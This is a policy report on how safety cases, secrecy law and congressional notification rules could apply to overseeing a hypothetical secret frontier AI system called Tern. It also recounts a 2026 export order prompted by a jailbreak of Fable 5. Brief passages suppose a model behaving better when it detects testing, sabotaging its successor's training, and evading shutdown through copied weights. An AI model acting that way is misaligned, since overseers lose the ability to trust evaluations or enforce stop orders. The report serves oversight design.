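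Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew it existed. He lists a dozen faults he found in military safety cases generally, including great length, obscure language and equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards. Consultants often wrote the cases without seeing the aircraft, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was sound.

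Lord Cullen, whose inquiry had brought safety cases to the oil industry, heard similar complaints about the railways when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. One witness told him that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write shorter ones themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would look for danger instead of assuming safety, but defence authorities rejected the idea. In a 2009 statement on the *Nimrod Review*, he said the government had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and created an independent airworthiness authority.

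A developer could easily repeat these mistakes with Tern. Its safety case should give the number of unresolved hazards on the first page, and each reviewer should sign a statement of what she has read. The engineers who use Tern every day should be able to read the case and object to it. Nobody should treat a few months of internal use without incident as proof of safety, since 30 years of flying proved little about the Nimrod's safety.

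The ministry owned the Nimrod, flew it and approved its safety case, so no outside body could reject the case. In this respect, OpenAI's internal reviews are more like the Nimrod arrangement than the offshore one.

### Where the comparison breaks down

When the British regulator suspends a safety case, officials can see whether the platform has stopped, and the owner can't quickly build another. But a developer told to stop using Tern could run a copy in a different data centre. Copying a file is also harder to detect than taking chemicals, which leaves a gap in the accounts, because the original file stays where it was. An order to stop therefore has to cover every copy, and officials need computing records to check that the developer has obeyed it.

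Suppose an AI system called Tern changes every week, and each version needs three months' notice, as a material change to an oil platform does. The regulator would always have about 13 versions waiting for a decision. American nuclear rules would work better. A nuclear operator may change its plant without permission if the change stays within limits tied to the accepted safety analysis, but it must write down its reasoning and report the changes at least every two years. An AI regulator could likewise accept a range of abilities and permissions for Tern and require a new application only when a version falls outside that range. The developer would have to test each version to find out whether it did, and would need to report changes much more often than nuclear operators do.

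Failure rates are harder to estimate for AI models than for reactors. Reactor engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from decades of records on similar pumps, and a pump doesn't work better during an inspection. A new model has almost no history, and it may detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. An AI regulator therefore can't ask for a reliable estimate of the chance of disaster, and will have to rely more on strict limits on what a model can access.

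Inspectors are scarce. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission employed more than 2,500 people in the mid-2020s to oversee fewer than 100 power reactors and many smaller users of nuclear material. Its new inspectors usually train for more than a year before they qualify. Most people who could judge a frontier training run work for the developers, which can pay them far more than a government can. A new agency could more easily recruit specialists in security, auditing and accident investigation, who could check a good deal without knowing how to train a model.

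The table compares the four regimes with California's duty to report on internal use and with the EU Code of Practice. Kwon and Casper note that under the EU Code, a developer must submit the detailed Model Report when it puts a model on the market. For a purely internal system, the main document is the developer's general safety framework.

| Regime | What triggers the duty | What the state receives | Who checks | What the public sees | What happens on refusal |
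|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US nuclear power** | Plan to build or run a reactor | Safety analysis, operating limits, emergency and security plans | NRC staff, including inspectors on site | Most reports, without security details or trade secrets | No licence, fines, shutdown |
| **British offshore oil** | Plan to operate an installation | Design notice, then a safety case | The regulator; a verifier who reports to the operator | Leak statistics, but not normally the case | The platform may not operate |
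| **US medicines** | First trial in people | Laboratory and animal results, manufacturing details, trial plan | FDA reviewers, an ethics board, occasional inspectors | Possibly nothing at first | The trial may not start, or must stop |
| **Chemical weapons** | Quantity of a listed chemical; a challenge by another state | Sites, approximate quantities and purposes | OPCW inspectors, with managed access | Totals | Warrants and fines for companies; loss of rights for states |
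| **California SB 53** | Training computation and revenue | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | No required outside check | The safety framework, but not the summaries | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Signing the Code and placing a covered model on the market | Safety framework and Model Report | The AI Office | Summaries where needed to reduce systemic risk | Fines or restrictions under the AI Act, where it applies |

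## How governments oversee their own secret programmes

In the nuclear, oil, medicine and chemical-weapons regimes, governments check somebody else's work. When a government runs a secret programme itself, or hires a company to run one, the officials responsible for the work also decide who may know about it. In the United States, Congress is the main outside check, and several statutes set out what officials must tell it and when. Some of these rules would already apply to an AI project that the government paid for or took over.

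### How private work becomes a state secret

The strongest American secrecy law concerns nuclear weapons. It covers "Restricted Data", which federal rules reproduced by FindLaw define as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, or the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has released from the category. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data, so under the Atomic Energy Act an idea can be secret from the moment somebody has it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

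The Energy Department's rules narrow this power. Under *Can information generated by private entities*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and must do so in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, but need not give details. In 2001 it used the power on SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed.

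No court has settled whether the government can constitutionally do this to private citizens. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an account of the hydrogen bomb that a writer had put together from unclassified sources, but dropped the case before a final ruling.

If Tern, the invented model from earlier sections, worked out a practical bomb design, that design could be Restricted Data. A model that was only very good at hacking would fall outside the definition, so Congress would need a new law to restrict its weights in the same way. That law would need a clear threshold. Nuclear officials faced the same problem with new methods of separating isotopes, a step in making bomb material. They let research on a new method stay unclassified until the method shows a reasonable potential to produce useful quantities. An AI law could likewise apply only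 to models that reach a set score on a hacking test. Without a threshold, researchers might not know whether discussing their own work was a crime, a complaint American physicists made in the 1940s.

The Commissioner for Patents must order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if an agency decides that publishing it would harm national security. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of order. The mildest mainly prevents illegal exports, another makes the applicant treat the invention as classified, and the third covers cases that fit neither. Each order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. An order can cover an invention that a private company developed and owns entirely, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

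The latest official count, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, is 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. *Your patent sucks*, a video transcript, gives 6,543 for fiscal 2025. The transcript is a weaker source, but its figure is consistent with *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page evidently updated since then, which lists 102 new orders and 30 withdrawn ones for fiscal 2025 (6,471 + 102 − 30 = 6,543). Private inventors received about one in eight of the new orders between fiscal 2020 and 2025, and none in 2024.

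An applicant can petition to have a secrecy order lifted, but the patent office expects only about five such petitions a year. Many of the inventions come from government work, so their owners may not want to object. Private inventors can seek compensation, though it may be small. Two inventors who sued the Air Force over a secrecy order settled for $63,000 in 2015.

Secrecy orders would do little about secret AI development. A government issues one in response to a patent application, and a developer that treats Tern's training method as a trade secret will never file an application. Even if the developer did file, the order would restrict what it could tell others about the method but would not stop it from training models.

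### Clearing a company

A company needs a security clearance before it can hold classified material. A government agency or cleared contractor that has classified work for the company must sponsor it. Officials then examine who owns and controls the company. Senior managers need personal clearances, and the company must appoint people to run its security and watch for insider threats. If foreign owners have influence over the company, it may have to put cleared American directors in charge of the secret work and keep the owners out of it.

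Many AI developers would find these requirements hard to meet. Full clearances generally go only to American citizens, and frontier laboratories employ many researchers from abroad. SSI, which has offices in California and Tel Aviv, might have to keep the secret model from some of its small staff, leaving fewer colleagues able to notice a mistake.

Contractors' security also fails fairly often. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency recorded 815 security violations at cleared contractors' sites in fiscal 2025. In September, about 30 per cent of the cases were still open, and had been for an average of 101 days.

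A security clearance protects secrets, but it doesn't make the work safe. A security inspector might find Tern's weights on an unapproved computer but never ask whether Tern was sabotaging its successor's training. A classified AI project would need a separate safety reviewer who had clearance and didn't report to the project's managers.

### What Congress hears before a programme starts

The Defense Department runs much of its most sensitive work as special access programmes, which have stricter access rules than other classified work. Under section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the department may not start one until 30 days after it notifies the defence committees of Congress. Those committees are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers and the appropriations subcommittees on defence.

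The same section calls for annual reports that describe each programme, its milestones, and its past and expected costs. According to an editorial note in the Code, this duty ended on 31 December 2021, though Congress may have restored it elsewhere. The note doesn't affect the 30-day rule. When the Secretary of Defense thinks a detail is too sensitive for a report, he can leave it out and give it only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee and subcommittee, at most twelve people in total.

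Other departments must also report on their special access programmes every year, under a section of the U.S. Code called *Reports relating to certain special access programs and similar programs*. Congress has also tried to cover secret programmes that fall outside other rules, including any the President sets up. The U.S. Code's *Congressional Oversight of Sensitive Programs Not Covered by Other Provisions of Law* requires whichever part of government runs such a programme to notify the two party leaders in the Senate, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader, then wait 30 days. It can't spend any money on the programme until it has briefed them. A secret AI project run from the White House would probably fall under this section.

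The legislators who receive these notices can ask questions, object in private and try to cut a programme's funding, but they can't veto it. Control over funding works well for an aircraft or a satellite because the government pays for it, but a frontier AI developer may have billions of dollars from investors. If the government gave Tern's developer only advice, protection from spies and classified test data, Congress would have almost no budget to cut, and officials could argue that there was no government programme to report. An AI law should therefore require notice whenever an agency gives a developer substantial secret help, whether or not it pays for the model.

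Congress may also hear from the people doing the work. Under a provision next to the reporting rules, secrecy agreements signed by people outside government who take part in intelligence activities cannot bar them from telling Congress what they know. This would help an engineer on a classified AI project, provided the person she told had clearance.

### Covert action and the eight leaders

A covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. The President must sign a finding, a written decision that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the President can decide first and sign within 48 hours. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the congressional intelligence committees should normally receive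 the finding before the action begins.

In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the President may limit access to the finding to eight leaders in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) explains that these are the four party leaders and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, known as the Gang of Eight. The President must give them written reasons for limiting access, tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists, and describe it to those members in general terms. After 180 days, the President must show the finding to all the members or give the eight leaders a new statement of reasons. The President must also keep a record of who received the finding and when.

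The law on covert action covers how the government uses a model but not how anyone builds it. Training Tern in secret would not be a covert action, because it isn't an attempt to influence events abroad. Using Tern to disrupt a foreign bank while hiding America's role could be. But the definition excludes traditional military activities, and Congress has put secret military cyber operations in that category. If the armed forces used Tern for a sensitive attack, the defence committees would normally hear about it afterwards, within 48 hours.

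The law also lets the President give no advance notice at all if he informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay. In January 1986, President Reagan signed a finding on secret arms sales to Iran and told the CIA not to inform Congress. Legislators learned of the sales ten months later, in November, after a Lebanese magazine exposed them. Congress has since tightened the rules, but it has never defined "timely". A similar rule for AI developers should set a deadline in days, since a frontier model can go through dozens of versions in ten months.

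### What Congress knew about the bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, and for a long time officials hid the money in general Army budgets. In February 1944, when they needed more money, War Secretary Henry Stimson and two colleagues told three House leaders what it was for. In June they told four senators, bringing the number of members of Congress officially told about the bomb to seven of 531.

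As a senator investigating waste in war spending, Harry Truman asked about an enormous plant at Hanford, in Washington State. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked him to leave it alone, and he agreed. Truman had his first full briefing on the atomic bomb project on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became President.

Soviet intelligence knew far more about the bomb than Congress did. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. He first met his courier in New York in February 1944, the same month the House leaders heard about it. He later moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, where Theodore Hall and David Greenglass were also Soviet spies. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American plutonium design.

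This supports Kokotajlo's claim that secrecy can deceive a country's own representatives more than its rivals. But Germany and Japan learned very little, and a public debate in 1943 might have told them more. The case is stronger evidence for briefing a small group. The spies were scientists and technicians inside the project, so briefing a committee of twenty legislators with a few cleared advisers would have told the Soviet Union little it didn't already know. Those advisers could have asked about cost, safety and use while decisions were still open.

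### Legislators who cannot ask for help

Legislators who know about a secret programme may still be unable to act on it. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, heard about a secret National Security Agency programme that monitored communications without warrants. He was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities", and kept a sealed copy of the letter. The programme continued, and the public did not learn of it until the *New York Times* reported it in December 2005.

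That programme collected intelligence and was not a covert action. *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, in the U.S. Code, requires agencies to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of such work. The duty applies only as far as protecting sensitive sources and methods allows, and officials have used that qualification to brief only a few leaders. In 2010 Congress added the 180-day review of restricted findings and the general description for other committee members. The covert-action law still doesn't guarantee that a legislator can bring an adviser to a restricted briefing.

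The problem would be worse with AI, because the evidence is more technical. A senator who heard that Tern's monitor had caught 45 of 50 planted flaws might not know which assumptions to question. A useful AI briefing therefore has to include at least one cleared technical adviser who works for Congress rather than for the agency or the developer.

Officials reply that each extra person who knows a secret might leak it. Congress has partly accepted this argument. In the 1970s, officials had to report covert actions to as many as eight committees. The Congressional Research Service (2006) explains that in 1980 Congress limited the reports to the two intelligence committees and allowed advance notice to go to the eight leaders alone. The surveillance case is some evidence against the argument, because the programme leaked even though very few legislators knew about it, and a Justice Department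 lawyer later said that he had contacted the *New York Times*.

A wider briefing adds less to the risk of a leak when many people already know. If each person who knows has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of leaking in a given year, a project with 1,000 insiders has a 39 per cent chance of at least one leak that year. Telling 100 legislators and advisers as well raises the chance only to 42 per cent. In a project with 50 insiders, the same briefing would raise it from about 2.5 to 7 per cent. The objection is therefore stronger for an AI project with a tiny staff than it was for the Manhattan Project. But adding eight people to the 50 raises the chance only to about 3 per cent, so the leaders could each have some expert help with very little added risk.

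### The export order on Fable 5

The US government has already used a national security power to restrict access to AI models. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for the public. A few days later, on 12 June, the government directed the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says this included its own foreign employees. The company then switched off both models for every customer to comply.

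The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable's safeguards and reach the hacking ability of Mythos. A trusted partner had reported it. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies the partner as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. The technique was to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government doesn't appear to have published evidence that would let outsiders judge who was right.

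Officials did not publish the order or explain its legal basis at the time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment about sales to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. If Commerce used that power, it is unclear how officials connected a method of finding software flaws with weapons of mass destruction.

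The letter that ended the controls fits this explanation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on 30 June that the models no longer needed a licence for export, including "deemed export" (quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is why the order applied inside Anthropic's own offices.

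The suspension had lasted 18 days. About a week before it ended, Commerce let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American companies and government agencies. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the President's order of 2 June had disclaimed any power to require approval before a release. Access began to return on 1 July. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither side said what had changed technically. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

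Commerce could send a similar letter about Tern while Tern was still secret. The letter could take effect within hours, and the public might never learn about it. Because it would apply to foreign staff, it could also remove many of the researchers from the project. But American employees could still use Tern for anything they liked, and the letter would not stop Tern from attacking another company. The developer could ask Commerce to reconsider, but the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary court review.

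Commerce would also have to know about Tern first. Fable was on sale, so a partner could test it and report a problem. A licence rule covering every model above a size limit would instead make the developer responsible for telling Commerce about the model. The Biden administration wrote such a rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

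### A Manhattan Project for AI

Some people want the government to build advanced AI itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. It proposed long-term contracts for AI and computing companies and priority access to supplies. The recommendation didn't include a plan for congressional oversight, although officials had told almost nobody in Congress about the original Manhattan Project.

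Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the government would take over the most advanced work and move a few hundred researchers to a secure site. He thought a project under a democratic government's chain of command and constitutional checks would be safer than one under a private chief executive. He may be right, but these checks work only if somebody in Congress or the courts knows enough about the project to use them.

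The federal AI bills described earlier cover what companies report to agencies. Judging by their published summaries, none would require the government to tell Congress about its own classified AI projects. Congress could base such a duty on existing rules. Suppose the Defense Department decides on 1 March 2027 to fund a secret successor to Tern. If it notifies the defence committees that day, it can start on 31 March. If it could then restrict the safety findings as the President restricts a covert-action finding, the full committees might not see them until 28 August. Tern changes every week, so the findings would be about 25 versions out of date. A 30-day limit on the restriction would suit AI better.

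The table shows what each existing mechanism would do with Tern.

| Mechanism | When it would apply to Tern | Who would be told | How soon | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Restricted Data** | Tern produces nuclear weapons information | The developer; the public would learn only that a decision existed | When the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy decides | The developer, in court, though the constitutional question is unsettled |
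| **Patent secrecy order** | The developer applies for a patent on Tern's methods | The applicant | After agencies review the application | The applicant, by petition |
| **Contractor clearance** | The developer takes on classified work | The sponsoring agency and security officials | Before the developer gets classified material | Officials, by refusing clearance |
| **Special access programme** | The Defense Department makes Tern part of one | Defence committees, with some details for at most twelve members | 30 days before the programme starts | Committee members, in private or by cutting funds |
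| **Other secret programme, including one ordered by the President** | A part of government outside the other rules runs a project using Tern | Four leaders of Congress | 30 days before the start, with a briefing before any spending | The four leaders, in private or by seeking to cut funds |
| **Covert action** | The government secretly uses Tern to influence events abroad | The intelligence committees, or eight leaders | Normally before the action; otherwise "in a timely fashion" | The members told, without a veto |
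| **Export-control letter** | Commerce requires a licence before foreigners can use Tern | The developer | At once | The developer, mainly by appealing to Commerce |
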